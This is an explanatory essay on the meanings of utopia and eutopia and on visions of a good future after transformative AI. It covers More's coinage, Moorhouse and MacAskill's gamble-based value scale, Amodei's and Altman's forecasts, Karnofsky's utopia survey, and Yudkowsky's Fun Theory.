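# Utopia, Eutopia and the Case for a Blissful Galactic Civilization after AI

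## What utopia and eutopia mean

A utopia is an imagined ideal society. Writers have described such societies since antiquity, usually as a city or an island whose laws and customs spare its people the troubles of the author's own country. Much recent writing of this kind imagines what might follow advanced artificial intelligence, and the imagined societies have grown in scale. Some authors picture present life without illness, poverty and drudgery, while others picture a galaxy full of minds living in a bliss that no human has felt. People disagree about whether such a civilization would be good, could exist or should be a goal. Part of the disagreement comes from the words themselves, which have had more than one meaning from the start.

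### The two words

Thomas More, an English lawyer and statesman, coined "utopia" as the name of the island in his Latin book of 1516. He built it from the Greek *ou*, "not", and *topos*, "place". His earlier title, *Nusquama*, also means "no place", according to Thomas More Studies' *Commentary 2023 UTOPIA* (2023), so the name began as a joke about a country that does not exist. But "utopia" also sounds as if it contains the Greek *eu*, "good" or "well". All four editions that More helped to publish between 1516 and 1518 include a short poem in the island's voice. In it, the island says that Plato only sketched his city in words, while it has real laws, people and treasure, and should therefore be called "Eutopie: a place of felicity". The poem is supposedly by Anemolius, a nephew of the traveller who describes the island, whose name comes from the Greek for "windy". According to The Open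 Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*, the real author is unknown and may well be More.

Fitting (2009), in *A Short History of Utopian Studies*, points out that "utopia" came to mean a genre of literature only in the nineteenth century. Scholars then had to decide which books belonged to it. Lyman Tower Sargent, a political scientist, faced this problem when he set out to write a history of utopian literature in English and found far more of it than he had expected. He made "utopia" the neutral term. Sargent (1976), in *Themes in Utopian Fiction in English Before Wells*, defines a utopia as a prose story that describes an invented society in fair detail and sets it in a particular time and place. The term covers eutopias, utopian satires and, contrary to everyday usage, dystopias. A eutopia is the positive kind. Murphy, in *Eutopia*, quotes Sargent's 1994 definition, under which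 the author must intend readers of the time to see the society as "considerably better" than their own. Sargent, in *Rethinking Utopia and Utopianism*, treats utopianism as "social dreaming" and includes communes and social theory as well as novels.

Sargent's test requires only that a society be better, while dictionaries have set a higher standard. *Defining the Literary Genre of Utopia* (Suvin, 1973) examines an *Oxford English Dictionary* entry that gives "ideally perfect" as one sense and "an impossibly ideal scheme" as another. Suvin, a literary theorist, thought that requiring perfection misunderstood the genre. He argued that critics had no excuse for requiring more than a state radically better than the author's own after H. G. Wells had distinguished static utopias from ones that keep changing. The dismissive sense has survived anyway. Both Suvin and Sargent quote the historian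 Thomas Macaulay's version of it: "An acre in Middlesex is better than a principality in Utopia."

According to the SF Encyclopedia, the historians Frank and Fritzie Manuel argued that utopian thought shifted when writers stopped describing a better place and began to describe a better time. Readers can compare their own country with an imaginary island without asking how probable the island is, but a society set in the future amounts to a claim about what could really happen. Nearly all visions of life after AI are set in the future, so it is fair to ask whether physics permits them and how likely they are.

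Two recent works take "eutopia" from More's pun and give it different meanings. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, describes utopia as "reassuring, unsurprising, and dull" and says a eutopia would frighten a visitor from our time because it is better than our time. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill wanted a word that didn't suggest perfection. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they use "eutopia" for a future that comes close to the best humanity could feasibly achieve, with the threshold at 90% of that value.

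| Word and user | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Utopia, general sense | Any imagined ideal society. This use leaves open whether such a society is possible. |
| Utopia, pejorative sense | A plan for society that the speaker thinks naive or impossible. |
| Eutopia, Yudkowsky | A world better than ours that would shock us if we arrived in it without slow adaptation. The shock comes from the improvement, not from a hidden flaw. |
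| Eutopia, Moorhouse and MacAskill | A future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future. It need be neither perfect nor unique. |

A future can be a utopia in one modern sense but not the other, because Yudkowsky compares it with the sensibilities of people alive today, while Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it with the best future possible. A single planet whose people lived far longer and better than anyone does now, under customs that would appal a visitor from 2026, would fit Yudkowsky's description even if the rest of the galaxy stayed empty. But if every additional happy life makes the future better, that planet would achieve only a small fraction of what humanity could have done, and would fall well short of 90%. Conversely, a future could pass the 90% line and seem merely pleasant to a present-day visitor, though Yudkowsky would doubt that any future so good could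 be so comfortable.

### The world these visions assume

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition concerns effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Many of the grander visions also assume technological maturity, the state in which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. Bad outcomes would then result from the laws of nature, limits on matter and energy, or people's choices about how to use them, rather than from missing inventions.

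Two kinds of inhabitant recur in these discussions. A posthuman is a being descended from or modelled on humans whose capacities far exceed any present human's. A digital mind runs on a computer, whether someone copied it from a brain or built it as AI. The categories overlap, since an enhanced copy of a human brain would be both. Digital minds matter partly because there could be so many of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that, if there are vast numbers of digital minds, they will dramatically outnumber biological beings. Their lives might also be very unlike ours. For example, an operator could start a digital mind for one task and shut it down when the task is finished.

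These possibilities used to be speculation about the distant future. Moorhouse and MacAskill now argue that if AI drives an explosive industrial expansion, settlement of other star systems could begin within years or decades, and that the first settlers would capture essentially all the resources anyone will ever have. If they are right, a mistaken idea of the good society could become very hard to correct. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) therefore lists work that people could start today, including work on the governance of space, the values that developers give to AI and the rights of digital beings.

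### Wellbeing, and adding it up

Judging any of these worlds requires an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers have three main accounts. Hedonism holds that how well a life goes depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant its experiences are. Objective list theories hold that some things, typically knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, are good for a person regardless of how pleasant they are. Preference satisfactionism holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Its defenders disagree about whether the wants that count are the ones people actually have or the ones they would have after more information and thought.

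A mathematician might spend thirty happy years on a proof and die believing it correct, though its second page contains a fatal error that no one ever notices. A hedonist will think the error took nothing from her life, since it changed none of her experiences. An objective list theorist who counts achievement or knowledge will think she lost a great deal. So will a preference theorist, because the mathematician wanted a correct proof and did not get one, even though she never felt disappointed.

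Cases like hers are rare enough that the choice of theory seldom matters in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that all three accounts give fairly similar advice about helping people today. Money, education and health serve nearly any aim, and the objective goods that people seek mostly improve their experience as well. In a note to the essay, they suggest why this agreement should not reassure anyone. Each theory became popular by matching common intuitions about ordinary cases, but theories that agree on those cases can disagree elsewhere, much as different curves can pass through the same few points on a graph and then diverge. A technologically mature civilization would be far from the ordinary cases on which the theories agree.

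A future civilization could build what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist could consider a future full of them a triumph, while an objective list theorist could consider it an almost total loss. People might also engineer their own desires, and their children's, until mediocre circumstances satisfied them completely. A simple version of preference satisfactionism would imply that those people are well off. A version that counts only informed and reflective desires can avoid this conclusion, but its defenders must then explain which reflection counts when people can also redesign their capacity to reflect.

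An account of wellbeing covers one life at a time. To rank whole futures one must also combine lives, and the simplest rule is the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it. If *w*₁ is the first person's lifetime wellbeing, *w*₂ the second's, and so on up to the *n*th, then

V = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and miserable lives count as negative. Ten billion people at a level of 100 come to a trillion units. A trillion people at a level of 2 come to two trillion, and the total view ranks that second population higher even though each person in it is far worse off. Other views in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, reject this result by requiring each life to clear some positive level before it adds anything, or by giving weight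 to the average.

The total view doesn't specify what wellbeing consists of, so it is compatible with any of the three accounts. Combined with hedonism, it leads to the starkest vision in this literature, a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. A critic of that vision can object to the hedonism, to the summing of wellbeing, or to both.

### Comparing futures by gambles

It isn't obvious what Moorhouse and MacAskill's "90% as good" means when comparing entire histories, so they borrow from decision theory and define quantities of value through gambles. Future X is twice as good as future Y if a 50–50 chance of X or near-term extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. If the gamble is better than Y, X is more than twice as good.

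The same idea gives every future a numerical value. Extinction, meaning that no humans remain and no morally valuable successor replaces them, has value 0. A best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, has value 1. A future between these has value *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

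Suppose that, on some moral view, a guaranteed peaceful and prosperous Earth is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. If extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, this Earth has a value of 0.3. Suppose also that a flourishing civilization across the solar system is as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction, which gives it a value of 0.6. A coin toss between the solar-system civilization and extinction is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the guaranteed Earth, so the larger civilization is exactly twice as good. If the chance of getting the larger civilization fell to 40%, the gamble would be worth 0.24, and the guaranteed Earth would be better.

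Whether one future is twice as good as another depends on which outcome is assigned a value of zero. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the zero point of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, futures worse than extinction have negative values. For example, a dystopia has a value of −1 if an even chance of that dystopia or the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

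The method rests on four assumptions from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. First, any two prospects must be comparable, so either one is better or they are equally good. Second, rankings must be transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Third, whenever A, B and C are ranked this way, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Fourth, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two prospects must not reverse their order. The first assumption is the most contestable here. Someone might hold that neither a world of monasteries nor a world of carnivals is better, and that they are not equally good either. On that view, there may be no number that expresses how good each is. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a note that the assumption is "very substantive".

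A number such as 0.8 also does not show how much happiness, knowledge or anything else a future contains, or why the future received that rating. On one view, a modest future might rate 0.8 because extra size adds little value, and on another because safety matters a great deal when the alternative is extinction.

It can also produce verdicts that most people would resist. A gamble with a 60% chance of a eutopia in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense and a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the best feasible future. It therefore beats any guaranteed future worth less than half of the best feasible one, however pleasant that future is to live in. They admit that this is not intuitive for futures that would seem truly wonderful, and they rely on their argument that many such futures do score below half. A note in *No Easy Eutopia* explains that a person can judge a gamble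 more valuable than the safe alternative and still accept a prohibition on taking it. They might think, for instance, that it is wrong to stake other people's lives on such odds.

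## Concrete visions: present life with its problems removed

The least demanding visions of a good future keep life as we know it but remove its worst parts, such as cancer, hunger and dangerous work. People still have human bodies and families, and they spend their evenings in ways we would recognise. Hedonists, objective list theorists and preference theorists could all welcome such a world. The heads of AI companies mostly describe the future this way too, at least in public.

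### What AI company leaders promise

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published a detailed vision of this kind in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks lasting weeks. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026.

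Even such a system would have to wait for cells to grow and for one experiment to finish before the next could begin. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days. His estimate for biology depends on the claim that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, of which there is perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that talent is scarce and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, fitting fifty to a hundred years of progress into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

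| Area | What Amodei thinks could happen | His grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infections | Twentieth-century progress and mRNA vaccines |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths fall by 95% or more | Death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades |
| Lifespan | People live to about 150 | Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century |
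| Mental illness | Most conditions become curable, including depression and schizophrenia | Neuroscience also depends on a few key discoveries |
| Poor countries | Economies grow by 20% a year, as a "dream scenario" | Several East Asian economies sustained about 10%, and AI-accelerated technologies might add as much again |

The cancer forecast requires faster medical progress than the current trend. If death rates fell by 2% a year for a century, they would end up about 87% lower, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. The argument about lifespan is weaker. As Amodei acknowledges, the gains of the twentieth century came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, whereas a lifespan of 150 requires slower ageing. He replies that long trends often continue by new means, and that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. Growth of 20% a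 year would bring sub-Saharan Africa close to China's current income per person, but only if it lasted the full decade. Ignoring population growth, an income of $2,000 would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten.

Amodei wrote that, on an aggressive timeline, the medical advances could come seven to twelve years after his essay, between 2031 and 2036. He is much less confident about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and thinks people will have to fight for both. He expects mind uploading, the copying of a human brain into software, to take longer than the ten years he considers. He answers readers who find all this tame by saying that tame is good, because society can absorb only so much change at once.

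Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written shorter and vaguer essays. In one from early 2025, which PC Gamer quotes, he expected life to "go on mostly the same in the short run", with people still falling in love and hiking, but he thought that within a decade everyone on Earth might be able to accomplish more than the most influential person can today. A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) predicted that AI systems would probably reach novel insights in 2026 and that robots might do tasks in the physical world in 2027. He wrote that people in the 2030s would "still love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes", but he also expected that decade to differ wildly from any before it. According to Heise's *Altman*, the developments he considered possible by 2035 included the start of space colonisation and direct connections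 between brains and computers.

Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that families and lakes are a low bar, since people had both in 1000 BCE. That seems right. A list of things that will survive may calm people who fear losing them, but it doesn't tell anyone how much better life would be. Altman states a larger hope in an earlier post, where he wants AI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe". Basu quotes that post in *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society* and praises Altman for acknowledging the "massive risks" on the way. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is more critical of *The Gentle Singularity*, and summarises its thesis as the claim that AI is all upside.

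OpenAI's statements of 2026 are more specific about work, money and control. In April it proposed a public fund that would invest in companies profiting from AI and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to CzechCrunch's *Superinteligence je za dveřmi, varuje šéf OpenAI a má radikální plán*. It also suggested that firms try a 32-hour week without cutting pay. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, which ended much hard household labour and then made possible things nobody had planned. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", an artificial general intelligence to use for their own ends. But they also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. People would still decide what is worth doing. In November, OpenAI's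 *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might make it hard to reach the grander futures that other writers imagine, in which minds far beyond ours do most of the living and deciding.

Altman has also revised his expectations about speed. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said in an August 2026 interview that when GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, but that he now thought he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He gave himself as an example, since he still copied and pasted his way through emails and to-do lists although he had OpenAI's own coding agent. His experience supports Amodei's claim that people's unwillingness to change their habits is one of the limits on progress.

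These visions leave out most of what happens after the cures. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of the field on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus. Some goods stay scarce however rich everyone becomes, because only one person can own the house with the best view. The survey also argues that a world probably could not stop at the cures, since an AI able to eliminate cancer could do much more, and someone would use it that way. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture on OpenAI's site that gives its author's own views, makes the related complaint that technologists have plenty of ideas about machines but no positive account of the institutions that would govern a world in which companies no longer need human workers.

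The criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, who spends two of his five main sections on government and work. Still, he admits he has no clear answers about how people would earn a living once AI does everything more cheaply, and suspects a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. Altman seems to have put off such questions until recently. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence.

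### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Amodei spends most of his essay on diseases and incomes and very little on what people would do all day. That may be wise, since Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for detailed descriptions of ideal societies and found that they nearly always repelled him. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he argues that they tend to sound dull, as George Orwell had also complained, as well as homogeneous and alien.

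Descriptions of utopia sound dull because the author has removed conflict. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and friendships often grow out of shared trouble or jokes at someone's expense. The descriptions sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of living in detail, so readers imagine everybody living that way. They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they could not easily name, so an invented world always seems to lack something. Karnofsky suspects that a description of our world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago.

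Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose their jobs, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. The community also raises children collectively, forbids personal thanks, and employs counsellors to supervise behaviour. These details make the picture worse, and he thinks the book ends up sounding almost exactly like *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's dystopia about a society engineered for contentment. He thinks Huxley hardly needed to add anything sinister, since a detailed enough description of a future already makes readers worry about dullness and conformity.

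Karnofsky concludes that utopias are hard to describe and that this gives us little reason to think them impossible. The first claim is convincing, but the second needs some care, because readers can also be uneasy about a real fault. A community that supervises its members' behaviour threatens their freedom, however well a novelist describes it. To tell whether a real fault is causing the unease, one would have to change the description and see if readers still object. If they stop objecting once they learn that Skinner's villagers may live in nuclear families and thank whomever they like, they were objecting to the rules. If they still object, they may only miss the life they are used to.

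An author can also promise freedom without describing life in detail. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people form voluntary communities and can leave any they dislike. This framework doesn't force a particular way of life on anyone, but readers can't picture an ordinary day in it, and Karnofsky thinks this is why such visions fail to move people.

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to escape the problem by describing a range of worlds, from conservative to radical. The most conservative is the present world without cancer but otherwise unchanged. Readers can then remove hunger, violence and anything else they consider plainly bad. At the radical end, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time, for example by reliving one lovely moment forever, with no memory of the previous times so it never gets boring. Karnofsky doesn't expect this world to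 attract many people, and includes it to mark the end of the range.

Karnofsky finds the worlds in between more promising. In one, nobody needs to work for food or medicine, and artists have far more powerful tools. A "song" might begin with fifty years of a simulated life in which the listener marries, loves someone for decades, slowly loses them and divorces. It ends soon afterward, when the listener walks into a bar where a band is playing music that fits the moment perfectly. People in this world still compete, envy each other and fail at their ambitions. A slightly more radical version adds meditation and similar practices that let nearly everyone take failure calmly. Karnofsky notices that this second version already sounds a little duller, although its people suffer less.

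Conflict can exist without hunger or violence, as many television programmes show. Karnofsky suggests in *Utopia links* that series such as *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso* give a sense of the more conservative of these two worlds. Their characters care a great deal about cakes and football matches even though neither their survival nor their income is at stake. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of dullness, but not to the other two charges, since some people would hate to live in such a world.

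His last proposal lets each person choose. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to the most conservative world, the most radical one and the two in between. People also choose how they will reconsider. One person might keep a secret code for leaving at any time, while another might forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years. Anyone may design another world and add a door. Karnofsky finds this arrangement more satisfying than any of the worlds behind the doors, and it deals with homogeneity better. But someone still has to set the rules for children born behind a door, who never stood in the waiting room. Adults who chose to forget face a similar difficulty, because they can't act on a change of mind for ten years.

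### What people told Karnofsky about utopias

Karnofsky also tested how widely utopias appeal. He collected the most attractive descriptions he could find, added several of his own, and asked several hundred people recruited online through Positly to rate them on a five-point scale. No description reached an average of 4. Single features scored much higher, with "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each getting at least 4.5.

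The best-scoring description was about freedom. People in it could do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with others, could buy and sell anything, and could choose their children's education. Technology had made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they wanted. This surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left, and a description centred on government did very badly. But in the winning description everyone also "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled" and has strong friendships, so respondents may have been rating the happiness as much as the freedom. A version without that part still came third, which suggests that freedom was part of the appeal. The other descriptions in the top five all emphasised plenty.

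Chance variation is a minor problem for a survey like this. If 300 people rate a description with a standard deviation of 1.2, the average has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, much smaller than the gap between 4 and 4.5. Selection bias is more serious. People who answer online surveys for money differ from everyone else, these respondents leaned heavily to one side politically, and a larger sample from the same source would lean the same way. The results are therefore very weak evidence of what humanity wants. Averages also hide disagreement. A score of 3.5 could mean that nearly everyone was mildly pleased, or that half the respondents gave a 5 and the other half a 2. A utopia that half the population loves and the other half dislikes might do very well behind one of Karnofsky's doors.

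Another reason whole societies score lower than single features is that people may reject a society over just one of its features. Suppose a description has ten features, each acceptable to 90% of people, and objections to each are independent. Only about 35% of people will then accept all ten, so a society can score low even when most people accept each feature. The statement "no one goes hungry" also omits what achieving it would require, so respondents who give it a 5 may disagree bitterly about the taxes or farming methods involved.

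The economist Robin Hanson, whom Karnofsky quotes, explains the high scores less charitably. He thinks people praise peace and fraternity because it makes them look good, while they really want conflicts in which they can rise above others. He calls their allegiance to utopia "paper thin". If he is right, a survey measures how people like to present themselves. But his argument applies much better to fraternity than to ending cancer or hunger, since parents who want their children to survive are hardly saying so to look good.

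### The apes and their bananas

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a different worry, that worlds like these are too small. He separates concrete utopias, described in specific and usually human-scale terms, from sublime utopias, which stress how far the good future exceeds our understanding. For example, a heaven where people sing hymns with angels and see their families again is concrete, while a heaven of eternal union with God, in a love that no finite mind can grasp, is sublime. The sublime heaven avoids the complaint that some people dislike hymns, but it gives people much less to look forward to.

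Carlsmith thinks that concrete utopias can help people care about a better world, and that some of them sound quite pleasant. One of his friends hopes to spend the future on a giant pile of pizza, playing video games. But Carlsmith objects that people may mistake such pictures for a forecast of the best that could happen. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans. The apes argue in favour that humans could have a lot of bananas. They are right, but they miss nearly everything that makes human life worth having. Carlsmith suspects that we make the same mistake when we picture the future as our own lives with the problems removed.

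Carlsmith's objection assumes that human bodies and brains will change substantially. He grants that if they stayed roughly as they are, concrete visions would have a better chance of capturing what is available. But he expects that our descendants could greatly extend their capacities, and thinks they would have strong reasons to do so once it was safe. Someone who rejects such changes, or who, like Amodei, is asking only about the next ten years, can accept the story about the apes and keep a concrete vision.

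Even with that assumption, the example shows only that our lists may leave out goods we lack the concepts for, as an ape's list would have left out algebra and string quartets. It doesn't show how much our lists leave out. To show that the familiar goods would be a small part of a very good future, Carlsmith needs separate evidence that the missing goods are enormous. He offers some, drawn from the best moments in people's lives.

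Bostrom's choice of fruit also matters a great deal, because apes with other hopes would have understood a good deal about human life. Suppose they had hoped for the company of their kin, time to play, a safe place to sleep and infants that survive. Humans still care intensely about all four, and most parents value their children more than algebra.

Carlsmith could reply that human friendship is far richer than anything between apes, because friends can talk, remember their youth and laugh about it together. The apes would have been right to hope for companionship, but they would have greatly underestimated how good it could be. This is a good reply, and the same may well be true of us and our descendants. But it makes the familiar goods more important, since the improvement is more of something the apes already valued. It doesn't support the idea that health, love and safety would stop mattering.

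The comparison also leaves out people alive now. No individual ape became human, and the apes that lived before us gained nothing from string quartets. A woman of seventy in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease has good reason to want a cure, whatever planet-sized minds might later enjoy. Her recovery may still be a tiny share of all the value in the future, depending partly on how many other lives there will be and how their value adds up. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill test a familiar kind of good world, their "common-sense utopia", against the best that humanity could achieve.

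One practical advantage of familiar visions over stranger ones is that people who disagree about nearly everything else can support them. Karnofsky's respondents rated the end of hunger far above any complete society, and Amodei argues that many attempts to imagine a good world arrive at roughly the same vision, because it is hard to argue against saving children from disease. People agree much more about which evils to remove than about what should replace them. Amodei's hope that a coalition of democracies will set the terms for everyone else, for example, would divide people immediately.

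The second advantage of a familiar vision is that people can check whether it has come true. Epidemiologists can count cancer deaths, economists can measure incomes, and Altman could look back after three years and see that he had misjudged the software industry. Nobody could check a promise of joys beyond comprehension in this way. Some familiar claims will still take a long time to settle. Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade he describes and not know it, since the first people to benefit would still have most of their extra years ahead of them.

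Karnofsky expects people to improve the world in small steps, not to choose a utopia from a list and build it. He expects them to abandon the changes that turn out badly and arrive somewhere far better than he can now picture. He points out that many things about the present would horrify a visitor from three hundred years ago, but someone who had lived through the whole period one change at a time might feel fine about them.

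## Eutopia as a better world that would disturb us

Yudkowsky imagined a horrified visitor from the past before Karnofsky did. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he uses Benjamin Franklin as the visitor to support his claim that a much better future would frighten us.

### Franklin's shock and ours

Yudkowsky thinks Franklin was clever and forward-looking enough to agree that life has improved since the eighteenth century. He also thinks our world would leave Franklin "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". People rarely notice how strange their own habits are, so Yudkowsky points to older ones. In a film from 1950 a man may slap a woman, and in the sixteenth century people set cats on fire as entertainment. The audiences presumably thought of themselves as decent. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

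1. A thoughtful person from the past would agree that our world is better than theirs and would still find parts of it shocking.
2. Our moral and practical views are no more final than that person's were.
3. So a future that improves on our world as much as ours improves on the past would probably shock us too.

Later shocks may be smaller if we have already corrected our largest moral mistakes, which would weaken the second premise. But people in most centuries could have believed the same about their own time.

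The first premise is less certain than it looks. Yudkowsky repeats the Franklin example in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), where one reader asks how we know the world has improved, and suggests that Franklin might be horrified because some of it is horrifying. A second replies that most of what horrified him would be either a real evil, such as nuclear weapons, or a broken taboo, such as gay marriage. A third points out that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values.

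Franklin could judge some of the changes by his own standards. He lost a four-year-old son to smallpox, and he could recognize its eradication through vaccination as progress. But he might still object to gay marriage. If we call that change progress anyway, we are relying on our own values, which we formed by growing up in the world we are judging.

### Orwell's toothache

Yudkowsky uses the argument to explain why literary utopias fail. He borrows the complaint about utopias from George Orwell, who made it in the magazine *Tribune* in December 1943 under the name John Freeman. Orwell's best example is the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*. Jonathan Swift meant readers to admire these horses, who live without quarrels, disorder or passion, but Orwell found them dreary and mainly concerned with avoiding fuss.

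Orwell and Yudkowsky explain the dreariness differently. Orwell thought people can imagine happiness only as relief from something. The poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem happy because they have enough to eat for once, and medieval poets loved spring because it brought fresh meat after months of salt pork. He compared someone who designs a perfect society to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. He concluded that socialists should know their general direction without trying to describe the details. Yudkowsky thinks utopian authors failed because they were trying to make the reader feel safe, so he recommends describing something less safe. If Orwell is right, this won't be enough, because a frightening utopia could still be lifeless unless its people have something to struggle with or look forward to.

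### Building a weirdtopia

Utopias and dystopias both confirm their author's opinions. A libertarian can describe a society of free traders or one that officials have crushed, and will feel vindicated either way. In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Yudkowsky suggests writing a third version, one that is arguably better than the utopia but goes against the author's sensibilities. He works through the example of the public understanding of science.

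| Version | How people treat science |
|---|---|
| Utopia | Most people have the equivalent of a degree, every child over nine understands evolution, and great scientists are as popular as rock stars. |
| Dystopia | People find science boring or suspect it of being treasonous, and the state bans stem cell research. |
| Weirdtopia | People keep science secret so that nobody spoils the surprise. Groups guard their findings with fearsome initiation rituals, and someone who knows only basic science may have made a revolutionary discovery. |

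The third version is attractive because secrecy would let millions of people discover the same law of nature and feel what Newton felt. When scientists publish, only one person or team can be the first to discover a law, and everyone else reads about it.

The idea also has obvious drawbacks. Scientists catch one another's mistakes by reading one another's work, so this society would contain many people like the mathematician who died believing in a faulty proof. Patients would die while a neighbour kept the cure to himself. That conflicts with Yudkowsky's own view that ending a disease matters far more than the fun of working on it. The idea therefore makes sense only where nobody's life depends on people sharing knowledge, perhaps because machines already apply all of it without revealing how.

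Even there, tastes would differ. One reader answered that the point of finding something out is to share it later. That person couldn't opt out, because if even a few people published their discoveries, they would spoil the surprise for everyone. People who want to share discoveries and people who want to make them for themselves would need separate worlds, like those behind Karnofsky's doors.

Yudkowsky left the third version blank for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind, and invited readers to fill it in. One reader proposed a "double-blind democracy", in which a citizen chosen at random serves as president for a year without knowing it. Officials follow the president around, note any remark that sounds like a decree, and enforce it after the term ends if the constitution allows. This is weird, but it is hard to see how it would make anyone better off. Most of the suggestions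 have the same problem, which is some evidence that improvements of this kind are rare or at least hard to think of.

Yudkowsky had earlier tried the exercise on a whole world, adding any arguably good idea that offended him. He found the result more attractive than any of his serious proposals, and he began to wonder whether textbooks spoil science and whether personal competition, which had appalled him, might be a legitimate motive. He may have learned something or merely talked himself into these ideas. He also suspected that a world that suits one person too well can be a trap.

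### Fun Theory

Anyone defending a strange world needs to explain why living in it would be good. Yudkowsky calls his explanation Fun Theory, which is about what people would enjoy once they could easily satisfy all their needs. An early page, *Fun Theory* (2002), discussed whether eternal life would be boring and whether we would run out of fun. The later essays start from the advice to picture an ordinary day after people have got used to utopia. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear of a heaven with no work and golden streets, but might be restless after two months there.

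**Novelty.** In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, the character Peer edits his own mind so that carving table legs fascinates him. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky objects that Peer learns nothing from the 162,329th table leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones. On this view, an experience is new only if you can learn something from it. As people get smarter, they learn faster and get bored sooner, but they can also take on problems that were beyond them before, so Yudkowsky wants people's intelligence to grow slowly throughout their lives.

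He has a mathematical reason to think the problems won't run out. Some simple computing machines eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The longest running times of such machines with *n* internal states, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, form a Busy Beaver sequence. No single method can calculate every number in the sequence, so larger cases keep requiring new ideas. This shows that the supply of hard problems is endless, but people might still get bored with mathematics.

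In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky would rather remove drudgery and keep difficult work that is worth doing. The essay begins with the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Good games take effort, so players will want software that helps them through the hard parts. One programmer then makes the game harder while another makes it easier, and the logical end is a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever.

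He distinguishes goals that matter because of their results from activities that are good to pursue. Curing cancer matters because of the result, so a scientist who had spent twenty years looking for a cure should take it if an alien offered it for thirty dollars. A foot race is an activity that is good to pursue, and it matters that the other runners are real, that the runner could lose, and that she runs with her own legs and experiences the race. A further problem is whether enough activities like this would remain once machines did everything better.

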